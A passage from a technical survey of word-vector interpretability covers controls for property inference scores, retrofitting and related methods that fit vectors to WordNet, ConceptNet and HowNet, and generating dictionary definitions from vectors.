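Part of the word-length score comes from the names of the features. Communication and Consequential are long names, so they get high values for most words. Across all 65 names, the order of the features for a six-letter word correlates at about 0.7 with the order for a five-letter or seven-letter word, but only about 0.2 with the order for a four-letter word. A model that returned the average profile for every word could therefore achieve much of the 0.71 score. The rest may reflect information about length, because long words tend to be rarer and BERT splits many of them into pieces, whose vectors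 Herasimchyk and colleagues averaged.

The same shortcut could inflate the score on Binder's real ratings, since some features apply to far more words than others. None of these studies reports what the average profile alone would score. The closest evidence is from Chersoni and colleagues, who got a correlation of 0.20 per word with random vectors. Those vectors also added noise to the predictions, so the average profile alone would probably score higher, but it is unclear by how much.

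Calculating a separate correlation for each feature avoids the problem. The average profile gives every word the same value for Loud, so it can't rank the words. Random vectors accordingly scored −0.01 per feature, while BERT and the best skip-gram vectors scored 0.77. An average profile also couldn't identify words by their ratings. It would return the same ten words every time and be right for 2 per cent of the 534 words, compared with 76 per cent for BERT. The vectors must therefore contain a good deal of information that predicts Binder's ratings for individual words.

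### Similar words or known features

Herasimchyk and colleagues accept that vectors and norms share something, and argue that it is geometry. To measure it, they took each word's predicted features, found the ten words with the most similar profiles, and checked how many were also among its ten nearest neighbours in the real norms. They call the result neighbourhood accuracy:

| | McRae | Buchanan | Binder |
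|---|---|---|---|
| Real features | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Random features | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Random numbers | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Word length | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

This measure separates the real norms from the fake ones much better. The scores for random features look like chance if the program looked for neighbours only within each batch of test words, as it apparently did. Each batch is a tenth of the words. For McRae or Binder that is about 54, so ten neighbours picked at random from the other 53 would be right 19 per cent of the time. For Buchanan it is about 444, which gives 2 per cent, so the McRae and Buchanan columns have different baselines. The separation also depends on the model. With the neural network instead of PLSR, word length scored 0.33 on McRae, close to the 0.36 for real features.

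High accuracy shows that the vectors can separate the words in a column of the norms from the rest, but the column's meaning comes entirely from the people who filled it in. If someone swapped the headings "has feathers" and "has wheels", the similarities between words would stay the same. A model trained on the swapped table would predict the new labels just as accurately, including that a kingfisher has wheels.

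The predictions are still useful because the real headings are correct, and a kingfisher does have feathers. But it is unclear what information the model used to make them. Feathers, beaks and eggs occur together, so a vector that only placed the kingfisher among the birds would be enough to predict all three. Herasimchyk and colleagues describe this as correlation through a common cause, since being a bird explains both the features that volunteers list and the words that appear near "kingfisher" in text.

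Other results fit this account. Label propagation, one of the methods Chronis and colleagues tried, relies only on closeness, passing features from known words to nearby unknown ones. It scored 0.32 on both McRae and Buchanan, not far below the best PLSR scores of 0.34 and 0.37. The predicted feature lists also fit. The kingfisher was given the features of birds in general, and gunfire those of guns. Destructive fires, which have no close relative in the norms, were wrongly given the features of being a mammal and being made of paper.

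The results on Binder's scales are harder to explain by categories alone. If the vectors only placed words in broad groups such as animals or tools, the model could predict many of the ratings correctly but would rarely identify a particular word among 534. BERT ranked the right word first 30 per cent of the time, which requires finer distinctions. These could still come from small groups, such as musical instruments, rather than from separate information about each feature.

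### Which comparisons still hold

The controls show that scores can't be compared between norms. BERT scores 0.25 on McRae and 0.18 on Buchanan, but the two norms have different ceilings and different numbers of features, so the difference doesn't show that BERT contains more of what McRae's volunteers listed. Comparisons between kinds of feature are also weaker than they look, even within Binder's norms, because people may agree less about some features than others, which would lower the correlation whatever the vectors contain.

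Comparing two sets of vectors on the same norms is safer, because both have the same ceiling and the same popular features. *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (Sullivan, 2025) does this with the McRae norms, using label propagation to predict the features. The predictions from a model that learns from logical diagrams of sentences had a correlation of 0.205 with the real features, compared with 0.167 and 0.134 for two BERT models trained on the same sentences and 0.247 for the original BERT. The ranking is informative if the gaps are larger than chance would produce. But because label propagation works from the distances between words, the ranking mainly reflects how closely each model's arrangement of the words matches that of the norms.

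The grammar experiments by Chronis and colleagues are the most convincing. They compare one word in two sentences using the same trained model, so the average profile and the word's usual features cancel out. The predicted value of "measure" for "meals" was 0.18 in "an ugly five meals" and 0.05 in "five ugly meals". Neither popular features nor the model's ceiling can produce that difference. The phrase may simply move the vector for "meals" towards those of words such as "days" and "feet", but that would still be useful to know when studying what a construction does to a noun.

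A new study could avoid most of these problems with little extra work. It would report the score of the average profile, or of the ten most common features, next to the model's score. It would also give correlations per feature, repeat the test with randomly assigned features that are as common as the real ones, and vary k in the upper bound as well as in the main experiment. Scores also depend on how reliable the human data are. Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIBE*, estimate that even a perfect model would reach a correlation of only 0.85 to 0.92 with the average of eight people's ratings. They also collected ratings of words in sentences; Chronis and colleagues had no such ratings to test against.

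None of this would show whether the vectors encode a word's features or only its category. Testing that requires words from a single category. For example, a model could try to predict which birds swim, or which are black. If the vectors encoded only that each word names a bird, the model would give the same answer for all of them and score no better than chance. To pass, it would need vectors that separate ravens from swans by colour. The overall scores on McRae, Buchanan and Binder mix such distinctions with the much easier one between birds and furniture.

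## Changing the distances between words to agree with a taxonomy

Many of the property inference results suggest that word vectors mainly record which words belong together. If so, a program can use a hand-built resource to correct those groupings directly. It might move "raven" closer to "crow" because WordNet lists both as birds, without giving any dimension a name. The aim is to make the distance between words depend on links that people wrote down as well as on shared neighbours in text.

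### Retrofitting

The simplest method, retrofitting, comes from Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014), in *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*. It starts with finished vectors and a list of linked word pairs, and looks for new vectors that make this sum as small as possible:

Ψ = Σᵢ [ αᵢ |qᵢ − q̂ᵢ|² + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ |qᵢ − qⱼ|² ]

- q̂ᵢ is the original vector of word i, and qᵢ is its new vector.
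- The inner sum runs over the words j that have a link to word i.
- αᵢ sets how strongly a word holds to its old position, and βᵢⱼ how strongly each link pulls. Faruqui and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 1 divided by the word's number of links.

The program updates one word at a time:

qᵢ = (αᵢ q̂ᵢ + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ qⱼ) / (αᵢ + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ)

With these weights, each word moves to the midpoint between its original position and the average of its linked words. Suppose a word starts at (1, 0) and has links to words at (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Each link has a weight of one half, so the word moves to

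[(1, 0) + ½ (0, 1) + ½ (0.6, 0.8)] / 2 = (0.65, 0.45)

The word vector's cosine with (0, 1) rises from 0 to 0.57, and its cosine with (0.6, 0.8) rises from 0.6 to 0.95. The linked words' vectors move too, so the program goes through the vocabulary about ten times, which takes around five seconds for 100,000 words.

Faruqui and colleagues tried four sets of links. Two came from WordNet, one with synonyms only and one that also included hypernyms and hyponyms. The third linked words that share a FrameNet group. The fourth was the Paraphrase Database (PPDB), which programs compiled by linking English words that share a translation, such as "jailed" and "imprisoned". The scores for GloVe were as follows, with correlations multiplied by 100 in the first three columns and percentages of correct answers in the rest:

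| | WordSim-353 | MEN | RG-65 | Film reviews | Synonym questions | Grammatical analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retrofitting | 60.5 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 79.6 | 89.7 | 67.0 |
| With PPDB | 59.3 | 75.1 | 79.6 | 81.2 | 94.8 | 66.6 |
| With WordNet, synonyms only | 61.0 | 73.7 | 79.4 | 80.3 | 94.8 | 54.6 |
| With WordNet, all three relations | 61.2 | 75.9 | 84.2 | 80.1 | 92.3 | 58.6 |
| With FrameNet | 55.2 | 70.1 | 75.7 | 79.6 | 92.3 | 60.0 |

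The synonym test has only 80 questions, so a gain of 5.1 points is about four more correct answers. FrameNet did worst, probably because its groups are so abstract that "push" and "growth" can share one. Across four types of word vector, PPDB, the only resource not written by editors, gave the largest gain most often. WordNet links also made the vectors worse at grammatical analogies, such as those that relate "walking" to "walked", because the links pull words together by meaning, regardless of grammatical form.

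Jo and Choi (2018), in *Extrofitting*, warn that retrofitting can overfit to its resource, and note that the WordNet links cover all the word pairs in SimLex-999 and RG-65. When they retrofitted GloVe to WordNet, the correlation rose from 0.371 to 0.470 on SimLex-999, but only from 0.513 to 0.523 on WordSim-353. Overfitting may not fully explain the smaller gain, because WordSim-353 ratings reflect association as well as similarity.

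### Pushing opposites apart

Retrofitting can only pull words together, so it can't separate opposites. Text-trained vectors place opposites close to each other because people use them in the same contexts. The five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in one set of GloVe vectors are pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced and inexpensive.

Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, added a push. They define the distance d between two words as 1 minus their cosine, and minimise the sum of three penalties:

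- For each pair of antonyms, the penalty is max(0, 1 − d), which disappears once the two vectors are at right angles.
- For each pair of synonyms, it is d itself, which disappears only when the vectors point the same way.
- For words that were close neighbours at the start, it is the amount by which their distance has grown. This preserves what the vectors learned from text.

After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "expensive" are costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey and afford. The correlation with SimLex-999 rose from 0.41 to 0.46 with PPDB synonyms alone, to 0.52 with WordNet antonyms alone, and to 0.58 with both. The antonyms helped more, although the lists contained only 12,802 antonym pairs, compared with 31,828 synonym pairs.

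The lists need not come from a dictionary. For a program that helps people find restaurants, Mrkšić and colleagues also treated "Chinese" and "Indian" as antonyms, because a search for one kind of food should not return the other. The program used the vectors to recognise rephrased requests. It tracked users' requests correctly 73.4 per cent of the time with counter-fitted GloVe, 72.5 per cent with plain GloVe and 68.6 per cent without any vectors. A large distance in such a space clearly means that the program should not confuse the two words, but it would mislead anyone who used the same vectors to study cookery.

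Counter-fitting moves a pair of words without comparing their new positions with those of other words. Its successor, ATTRACT-REPEL, described in *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017), requires synonyms to be closer to each other, by a fixed margin, than to the nearest other words in the same training batch.

### ConceptNet Numberbatch

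Numberbatch, the main dense competitor to Conception, applies retrofitting to a much larger network called ConceptNet. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes this network as a graph of over 8 million words and phrases with more than 21 million links. The links have 36 core types, such as IsA, PartOf and UsedFor. Most links come from Wiktionary, and others come from WordNet, volunteers' statements and online games.

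Speer and colleagues changed the procedure in several ways. A word with no text-trained vector gets an α of 0, so its links alone determine its position. A Czech word can therefore get a vector through its English translation. A word with an α of 0 and equal links to (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) would land at (0.3, 0.9). Links also differ in weight. After retrofitting, the program subtracts the average vector from every word, because otherwise highly connected words such as "person" pull all the others towards them. The program runs these steps on word2vec and GloVe separately, then merges the results into 300 dimensions.

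Numberbatch correctly answered 56.1 per cent of a set of analogy questions from American college entrance tests, slightly less than the average person who took the tests. According to *ConceptNet at SemEval-2017 Task 2* (2017), an updated version came first in both parts of a word similarity contest, one comparing words within a language and the other comparing words between languages.

### Length as a measure of generality

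All these links become symmetric in the calculation. If "dog" is close to "animal", "animal" is equally close to "dog", so the distance doesn't show which term is more general. Vulić and Mrkšić (2017), in *Specialising Word Vectors for Lexical Entailment*, use the length of a vector to record this. Cosine similarity ignores length, so changing the length doesn't affect the similarities.

Their method, LEAR, adds a term to ATTRACT-REPEL for each of about 1.5 million WordNet pairs in which y is a hypernym of x:

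(|x| − |y|) / (|x| + |y|)

Minimising this term makes the general word's vector longer than the specific word's. In one trained model, the lengths were 0.87 for "terrier", 2.64 for "dog", 8.57 for "mammal", 10.96 for "vertebrate", 11.91 for "animal" and 20.08 for "organism". For "dog" and "animal", the term is (2.64 − 11.91)/(2.64 + 11.91), or −0.64.

In 1,337 pairs such as fox and carnivore, LEAR gave the more general word the longer vector 96 per cent of the time. Looking the pairs up in WordNet identified the more general word 82 per cent of the time, so LEAR had learned something beyond the recorded pairs. With ordinary skip-gram vectors, the more general word had the longer vector in only 44 per cent of pairs, which is worse than guessing. LEAR's correlation with SimLex-999 was about 0.71 with or without the length term.

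Length is thus a single quantity with a stated meaning, and rotating the vectors doesn't change it. But the training rewards only the right order within a chain of hypernyms, so the lengths have no fixed unit. "Vehicle" has a length of 7.78 and its hypernym "transport" 8.01, a much smaller difference than the one between "terrier" and "dog". Similarly, the length of "device", 12.09, doesn't reliably show that it is exactly as general as "animal".

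### Measuring similarity in the tree

LEAR asks for the same closeness between a word and its immediate hypernym as between the word and a very remote one. A taxonomy contains enough information to tell these apart. The usual measure comes from Wu and Palmer, in *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection*, who devised it in 1994 to choose Chinese translations for English verbs such as "break", which has no single Chinese equivalent:

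sim(a, b) = 2N₃ / (N₁ + N₂ + 2N₃)

N₁ and N₂ are the distances from the two concepts up to the most specific concept that includes both, and N₃ is the distance from there to the root. Wu and Palmer counted the nodes on each path, but counting links is simpler. Take this small tree:

- entity
  - animal
    - bird
      - raven
      - wren
    - mammal
      - tiger

Raven and wren meet at "bird", one link above each of them and two links below the root, so their similarity is 4/(1 + 1 + 4), or 0.67. The other values follow in the same way:

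| Pair | Meeting point | N₁, N₂, N₃ | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| raven, bird | bird | 1, 0, 2 | 0.80 |
| raven, wren | bird | 1, 1, 2 | 0.67 |
| raven, animal | animal | 2, 0, 1 | 0.50 |
| bird, mammal | animal | 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 |
| raven, tiger | animal | 2, 2, 1 | 0.33 |

Raven and wren are two links apart, and so are bird and mammal, but Wu and Palmer's measure gives raven and wren a higher score because concepts lower in the tree are more specific. A measure based only on path length, like one defined in *Dense Embeddings Preserving the Semantic Relationships in WordNet* (2020), would score both pairs the same. *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (2011) lists a correlation of 0.80 between Wu and Palmer's measure and human ratings of noun pairs.

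### Weighting each link by taxonomic similarity

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic enrichment of neural word embeddings*, use this measure to set how close each linked pair should be. Their method, dynamic fitting, compares a word w with a linked word w⁺ and an unlinked word w⁻ that currently lies near the pair. The penalty is

max(0, sim(w, w⁺) + cos(w, w⁻) − cos(w, w⁺))

In the paper's simplified example, "tiger" has a taxonomic similarity of 0.85 with "mammal" and 0.55 with "animal". Under the formula, if the cosine of "tiger" with the unlinked word "garden" is 0.1, the penalty disappears when its cosine reaches 0.95 with "mammal" or 0.65 with "animal". The paper's text gives margins of 0.15 and 0.45, but these would pull "tiger" harder towards the more distant term, "animal", so the formula fits the stated aim better. The paper also prints Wu and Palmer's measure with an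 added logarithm and minus sign, which would give the least similar pairs the highest values.

Yang and colleagues combined this penalty with LEAR's length term and a similar penalty for antonyms, and applied the method to five types of vector. They used versions of BERT and GPT-2 that other researchers had already converted to one vector per word, so the enriched vectors don't change with the sentence. The correlations with SimLex-999 were:

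| | Skip-gram | GloVe | fastText | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Retrofitting | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Counter-fitting | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| LEAR | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Hierarchy-fitting | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Dynamic fitting | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Hierarchy-fitting is an earlier method from the same group that uses two fixed margins. Dynamic fitting does no better, so its advantage is not needing margins chosen by hand. The original skip-gram and fastText scores are suspiciously low. Jo and Choi measured 0.45 and 0.38 with widely used vectors of the same two types, and the gains would be much smaller if measured from those scores.

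The scores in the last row hardly depend on the starting vectors. Skip-gram rose from 0.13 and GPT-2 from 0.54, yet they finished within 0.03 of each other, which suggests that the final scores come mostly from the links rather than the text. The taxonomy was not the main cause of the gains. When Yang and colleagues removed the hypernym links, the scores of the static vectors fell by an average of 0.06, and those of BERT and GPT-2 barely changed. Removing antonyms as well lowered the scores of the two groups by a further 0.08 and 0.05 respectively, and removing synonyms lowered them by 0.44 and 0.23.

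The hypernym links mattered more on other tests. With dynamic fitting, vector length identified the more general word in 97 per cent of pairs, and GloVe's accuracy on analogies about hypernyms rose from 6.5 to 26.6 per cent. But accuracy on analogies about opposites fell from 20.3 per cent to below 1 per cent. For example, the enriched vectors completed "large is to small as long is to" with "smaller", "slim" and "tiny" instead of "short". A different penalty for antonyms raised accuracy to 36.6 and 42.7 per cent on the two sets of questions about opposites.

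### Words without links

A word that the resource omits has no links, so retrofitting leaves it in place while the words around it move. In *Post-Specialisation*, Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2018) found that over 650,000 synonym and antonym pairs covered only 16.6 per cent of the words in one set of skip-gram vectors. The same pairs covered 93.7 per cent of the words in SimLex-999, so that benchmark greatly overstates how much retrofitting helps a typical word.

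Their remedy is to train a neural network on the words that moved. The network learns to predict each word's new vector from its old one, then predicts new vectors for words without links. To test it, Vulić and colleagues deleted every link involving a benchmark word. ATTRACT-REPEL then left GloVe's SimLex-999 score at 0.408, while the network raised it to 0.603. With the links in place, ATTRACT-REPEL alone reached 0.690, so the network recovered about 70 per cent of the gain without any links for the test words. It recovered about half of the gain for skip-gram and about a third for fastText.

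This also helped with the practical task of replacing difficult words with simpler ones, where "automobile" should become "car" and not "driver". Accuracy with GloVe rose from 66.0 per cent to 67.6 per cent after ATTRACT-REPEL, and to 72.3 per cent after the network had moved the remaining words. *Adversarial Propagation and Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer of Word Vector Specialization* (2018) extends the approach to languages that have no such resource.

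### Tracing a similarity to a link

Higher scores on these tests don't make the vectors easier to understand, but retrofitting, unlike plain GloVe, lets a reader work out how much of the closeness between two words comes from text and how much from WordNet. In the worked step above, the word at (0.65, 0.45) has a dot product of 0.75 with its linked word at (0.6, 0.8). Its original vector contributes 0.30 of this, the link between the two words 0.25, and its link to the word at (0, 1) 0.20. In a full run the linked words also move, so the breakdown would have to trace their links too.

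The later methods make it harder to trace a change in distance to a specific entry. Counter-fitting corrected eight of the 17 worst errors that Mrkšić and colleagues listed for one set of vectors, including "cat" and "lion", which had been too far apart. Five of the eight pairs were not in the lists of synonyms and antonyms, so their corrections came from the combined effect of other links. Using a neural network to extend the changes to the whole vocabulary improves the similarities, but when it moves a word that has no links, no entry explains the move.

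The links also connect spellings rather than senses. WordNet lists "raven" as a verb alongside "devour", so retrofitting "raven" to its synonyms would move its vector towards words for eating, even when "raven" means the bird.

Retrofitting doesn't make the individual dimensions any easier to interpret. It only averages vectors, so rotating the starting vectors rotates the result in the same way, and the procedure can't favour an axis that means "bird" over one that has no clear meaning.

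The kind of link between two words is hard to recover from the finished vectors. Numberbatch's predecessor erased the links' labels before retrofitting, according to *An Ensemble Method to Produce High-Quality Word Embeddings* (2016), so a link from "dog" to "tail" pulled the words together in the same way as one from "dog" to "animal". Yang and colleagues kept the relations separate in training, then trained a classifier to name the relation between two words from their vectors. Enriching the vectors raised the classifier's F1 score from 0.42 to 0.61 for GPT-2 but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.40 for GloVe. Even with the enriched GPT-2 vectors, the classifier mistook 81 of 382 hypernym pairs for synonyms.

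## Using dictionary definitions to explain word vectors

Retrofitting can move the vector for "raven" closer to the one for "crow", but the new distance doesn't show how the two birds differ. A dictionary definition can show this because it gives both the general class that ravens belong to (the genus) and the features that distinguish them from other members of that class (the differentiae), while a category gives at most the genus.

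Most definitions combine a genus with differentiae. *Definition Modeling* (Noraset, Liang and colleagues, 2016) sorted 680 definitions of 100 random words and found this structure in 92 per cent of those from WordNet and 59 per cent of those from GCIDE, a free English dictionary. Another 32 per cent of the GCIDE definitions just gave a synonym.

### Pairing words through their definitions

Definitions can help to train the vectors. Tissier, Gravier and Habrard (2017), in *Dict2vec*, took every word that occurs more than five times in Wikipedia, about 2.2 million in all, and looked each one up in four online dictionaries. Only about 200,000 had a definition. From these they made two kinds of pair:

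- In a strong pair, each word appears in the other's definition, as with "car" and "vehicle".
- In a weak pair, only one does. The entry for "car" mentions "road", but not the other way round.

They added more strong pairs using each word's nearest neighbours in existing vectors, which gave 417,000 strong pairs and 3.9 million weak ones. Dict2vec then plays word2vec's guessing game with two extra terms. For a target word t and a true neighbour c, it minimises

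ℓ(vₜ · v_c) + βₛ Σ ℓ(vₜ · vᵢ) + β_w Σ ℓ(vₜ · vⱼ) + Σ ℓ(−vₜ · vₖ)

- ℓ(x) = log(1 + e^(−x)), a penalty that is large when x is very negative and close to zero when x is large.
- The words i are a few random strong partners of the target, and the words j a few weak ones. With βₛ at 0.8 and β_w at 0.45, a strong partner pulls nearly twice as hard.
- The words k are random words to push away. The program skips any that form a pair with the target.

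The scores below are average correlations with human ratings across 11 sets of word pairs:

| Training text | word2vec | word2vec, with the definitions added to the text | Dict2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million words | 0.453 | 0.562 | 0.564 |
| 200 million words | 0.471 | 0.533 | 0.569 |
| All of Wikipedia | 0.476 | 0.488 | 0.573 |

When there is little training text, adding the definitions to it works as well as pairing the words. When the text is all of Wikipedia, the definitions make up a tiny share of it, and only the pairs keep their effect. Tissier and colleagues tuned Dict2vec's settings on the same average that they report, which probably inflates its score a little. However, *Probabilistic Embeddings with Laplacian Graph Priors* (2022) reran both programs and again found that Dict2vec did much better than word2vec.

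Tissier and colleagues also conclude that dictionaries contain more information about meaning than WordNet does, but the evidence is weak, since pairs from WordNet scored between 0.559 and 0.566 in the same program. Dict2vec ignores the structure of a definition. It moves the vector for "car" closer to those for "vehicle" and "wheels", but the finished vector doesn't record that a car is a vehicle and has wheels.

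### Compressing a definition into a vector

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short vector and is trained to rebuild the input from that vector. Bosc and Vincent (2018), in *Auto-Encoding Dictionary Definitions into Consistent Word Embeddings*, built one that reads a definition word by word and produces a vector. A second part of the network then uses the vector to predict which words the definition contained, regardless of order. WordNet defines a hostage as a prisoner whom one party holds to make another meet its terms, so the network should predict "prisoner", "party" and "terms" from the vector for "hostage".

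Dictionaries are circular, because "prisoner" has a definition too. Bosc and Vincent therefore added a consistency penalty, and minimised

J = −α Σ log P(d | h_w) + λ Σ |E_w − h_w|

- h_w is the vector that the network computes from the definition of word w, and d is a word in that definition.
- E_w is the vector that the network uses for w when it meets w in other definitions.
- α and λ set the balance between rebuilding the definitions and keeping the two vectors for each word close together.

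They trained this network and word2vec on nothing but WordNet's definitions, with these correlations:

| | SimLex-999 | Its 333 strongly associated pairs | SimVerb (verbs) | MEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.345 | 0.160 | 0.364 | 0.599 |
| Autoencoder, no consistency penalty | 0.356 | 0.268 | 0.325 | 0.422 |
| Autoencoder with the penalty | 0.395 | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.492 |
| The same, starting from the word2vec vectors | 0.458 | 0.309 | 0.423 | 0.638 |

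The autoencoder's advantage is clearest on strongly associated pairs, where a model must separate similarity from association. "Coffee" and "cup" often occur together, but one is a drink and the other a container, so their definitions have little in common. "Coffee" and "tea" have similar definitions. On verbs, the autoencoder beat word2vec only when it started from word2vec's vectors. By itself, it was much worse than word2vec on MEN, which measures relatedness.

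The network can also make a vector for a new word from a single definition. On SimLex-999, the correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.275 for pairs with at least one new word, against 0.400 for pairs with none. A dictionary entry would thus have been enough to give "covid" a rough vector. In principle, a reader could also use the second part of the network to predict the words in a definition from any vector, but Bosc and Vincent tested the vectors only on similarity and relatedness ratings.

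### Building words from sememes

HowNet, a resource by Zhendong Dong and Qiang Dong, replaces free-form definitions with combinations of sememes, which are meant to be the smallest units of meaning. According to *Incorporating Chinese Characters of Words for Lexical Sememe Prediction* (2018), linguists used about 2,000 sememes to describe more than 100,000 Chinese words and phrases. The entry for "ironsmith" has the sememe "human", modified by "occupation", "metal" and "industrial", so it gives a genus and differentiae in a fixed vocabulary. HowNet also covers 104,025 English words, according to *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021).

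*Improved Word Representation Learning with Sememes* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2017) uses these entries to train skip-gram vectors on 2.7 billion words of Chinese web text. In its simplest model, a word's vector is the average of its sememes' vectors. "Havana" has four sememes, including "capital" and "Cuba", so its average includes one vector shared with other capitals and another shared with other Cuban things. The model learns each sememe's vector from all the words that contain that sememe.

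A more elaborate model gives each sense its own vector and mixes the senses according to the surrounding words. The weight of sense j is

exp(c · ŝⱼ) / Σₖ exp(c · ŝₖ)

where c is the average vector of the nearest words in the sentence and ŝⱼ is the average of the sense's sememe vectors. The Chinese word for "apple" can also mean the computer brand. In a sentence about the king of fruits, the fruit had a weight of 0.72. In one about a computer that wouldn't start, the brand had 0.87.

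| | Similarity, 240 pairs | Similarity, 297 pairs | Analogies, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 0.585 | 0.633 | 73.4 |
| Average of sememes | 0.589 | 0.640 | 71.9 |
| Senses weighted by context | 0.632 | 0.656 | 85.3 |

The simplest model is the easiest to interpret, because each vector is a sum of named parts, but it hardly improves on skip-gram. The better-performing model is harder to interpret because, in its published formulas, the sememes only set the weights, while the program learns each sense's vector freely.

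Part of the gain on analogies also comes from facts the annotators wrote into HowNet. Of the 1,124 questions, 677 are about capital cities, and HowNet's entry for "Havana" contains both "capital" and "Cuba". Nearly identical entries cause mistakes. The model often answered "grandfather" instead of "grandmother" because the two words share four sememes and differ in one. Niu and colleagues also dropped the relations between sememes, so the entry for "ironsmith" becomes an unordered set of labels in which "metal" counts as much as "human".

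### Writing a definition from a vector

None of these vectors is readable by itself. Noraset and colleagues proposed to translate a finished vector into a sentence, a task they called definition modelling. Their network takes a word2vec vector v, which stays fixed, and writes a definition one word at a time. Training raises the probability of the real definition D:

P(D | v) = P(d₁ | v) × P(d₂ | d₁, v) × P(d₃ | d₁, d₂, v) × …

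where d₁, d₂ and so on are the words of the definition. A gate, which the network learns, controls how much the vector counts at each step. It counts for more when the next word carries content, like "woman" in a definition of "feminine", than when it is "of" or "the". The best versions also read the word's spelling, which helps with endings such as "-ist".

Noraset and colleagues trained the network on the WordNet and GCIDE definitions of 20,298 words and tested it on 1,129 others. It defined "creek" as "a narrow stream of water" and "brawler" as "a person who fights".

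Six people then ranked four definitions for each of 50 words. They put the word's real definition first 58 per cent of the time, the best network's definition first 19 per cent of the time, and the real definition of the word's nearest neighbour first 16 per cent of the time. Chance could explain the difference in average rank between the last two. Much of the information the network used from a vector may therefore have been about which words were nearby, as in property inference.

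Of 200 generated definitions, 140 contained errors. Of those 140, 30 per cent were too vague, such as "a person who is a member of a ship" for "captain", which correctly identifies a captain as a person but omits what distinguishes a captain from the rest of the crew. Another 9 per cent gave the opposite meaning, such as "not directed to the center" for "inward". Noraset and colleagues attribute such errors to the word vectors, because text rarely states what a captain does and vectors separate opposites poorly.

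### How much comes from the vector

A fluent definition might depend little on the vector, because many English words have endings that suggest a stock phrase of the kind common in dictionaries. Noraset and colleagues tested this by replacing the vectors with random ones while keeping the spelling. Perplexity, roughly the number of words the network is choosing between at each step, rose from 49 to 100, and the network defined "creek" as "to make a loud noise".

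The control with random vectors shows that the network was clearly using the real ones, but not what it used them for. With random vectors, the network gave "creek" a definition suited to a verb, so some of the information it lost was grammatical. It still gave "mathematical", whose ending marks it as an adjective, a definition suited to an adjective, "of or pertaining to the middle", but the meaning was wrong.

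*Semeval-2022 Task 1* (Mickus, van Deemter and colleagues, 2022) set a stricter test in a contest that gave teams vectors and definitions in five languages and asked them not to use any other data. The vectors included word2vec vectors and ones that encoded only a word's spelling. The organisers compared the generated definitions with the real ones using BLEU, which measures shared words and short phrases on a scale from 0 to 1. Their own simple network scored 0.030 in English with word2vec vectors and 0.026 with spelling vectors. It scored higher with word2vec in all five languages, though usually only slightly, and no team scored above 0.033 in English.

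One team read 200 of the definitions its system generated and judged 52 per cent irrelevant and 23.5 per cent too vague. Another found that a lone comma or full stop could get one of the best BLEU scores in some languages, so the measure was part of the problem. Mickus and colleagues also point to the small training sets, and leave open whether vectors and dictionaries contain the same information.

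Segonne and Mickus (2023), in a paper also titled *Definition Modeling*, examined a generator that seemed to work well. They trained BART, a language model, to read a sentence with one word marked and to write that word's Wiktionary definition. If the model relied on meaning, it should do worse on words it had rarely seen. They sorted the test words by frequency in five million web documents and compared BLEU scores, here out of 100:

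| | More than five occurrences | One to five | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word visible | 9.1 | 11.2 | 10.9 |
| Word removed from the sentences | 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.9 |

Scores were no lower for rare words. Training on only one definition per word, which removes polysemy from the training data, lowered the scores by less than a point. The two researchers then rated 800 definitions by hand. On scales of 1 to 5, fluency averaged 4.4 and factual accuracy 2.7. More than a third of the definitions only restated the word in another form, as in "resembling or characteristic of clacking" for "clacky", and these got higher accuracy ratings than the rest.

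When a word's spelling gave no clue to its meaning, the model could base its definition on the sentence containing the word. "Suki" is a martial arts term for an opening that an opponent can exploit. Given a sentence in which a suki to the chest leaves a sword stuck, the model wrongly defined the word as a sword blow to the chest, though the definition got full marks for fluency.

Segonne and Mickus conclude that a model can write reasonable definitions with little knowledge of meaning, which casts doubt on the task as a test of word vectors. The ratings support this better than the removal experiment does. Removing a word hides its spelling, but it also hides which word it is, so BART can't use anything it had learned about the word's meaning. Still, the loss was about 6 points for rare words and 3.4 for common ones. This fits a reliance on spelling, since BART had less chance to learn what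 the rare words mean.

Their result doesn't contradict the random-vector control, because BART never receives a fixed word vector. The two studies suggest that a generator can draw on a vector and still produce much of its text from patterns. A stronger test would swap the vectors of two words with the same part of speech and the same ending. If the definitions didn't swap too, they wouldn't be faithful to the vectors, even if they were plausible.

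### Definitions in place of vectors

Most later generators take a sentence containing the word as input, as BART did. *Mark my Word* (2019) gives ambiguity as the reason, since a word on its own could have any of its definitions. The output therefore describes one use of a word instead of explaining a static vector. Some researchers have begun to use the definitions themselves as representations.

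Giulianelli, Luden and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Word Sense Representations via Definition Generation*, trained Flan-T5, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on about 200,000 dictionary definitions. They then gave it sentences from 1810–1860 and 1960–2010 that each used one of 46 English words, and after each one asked for the word's definition. To compare two uses of a word, they turned the two generated definitions into sentence vectors and took the cosine. Its correlation with human judgements was low, at 0.264, but higher than the 0.141 for the word's own contextual vectors.

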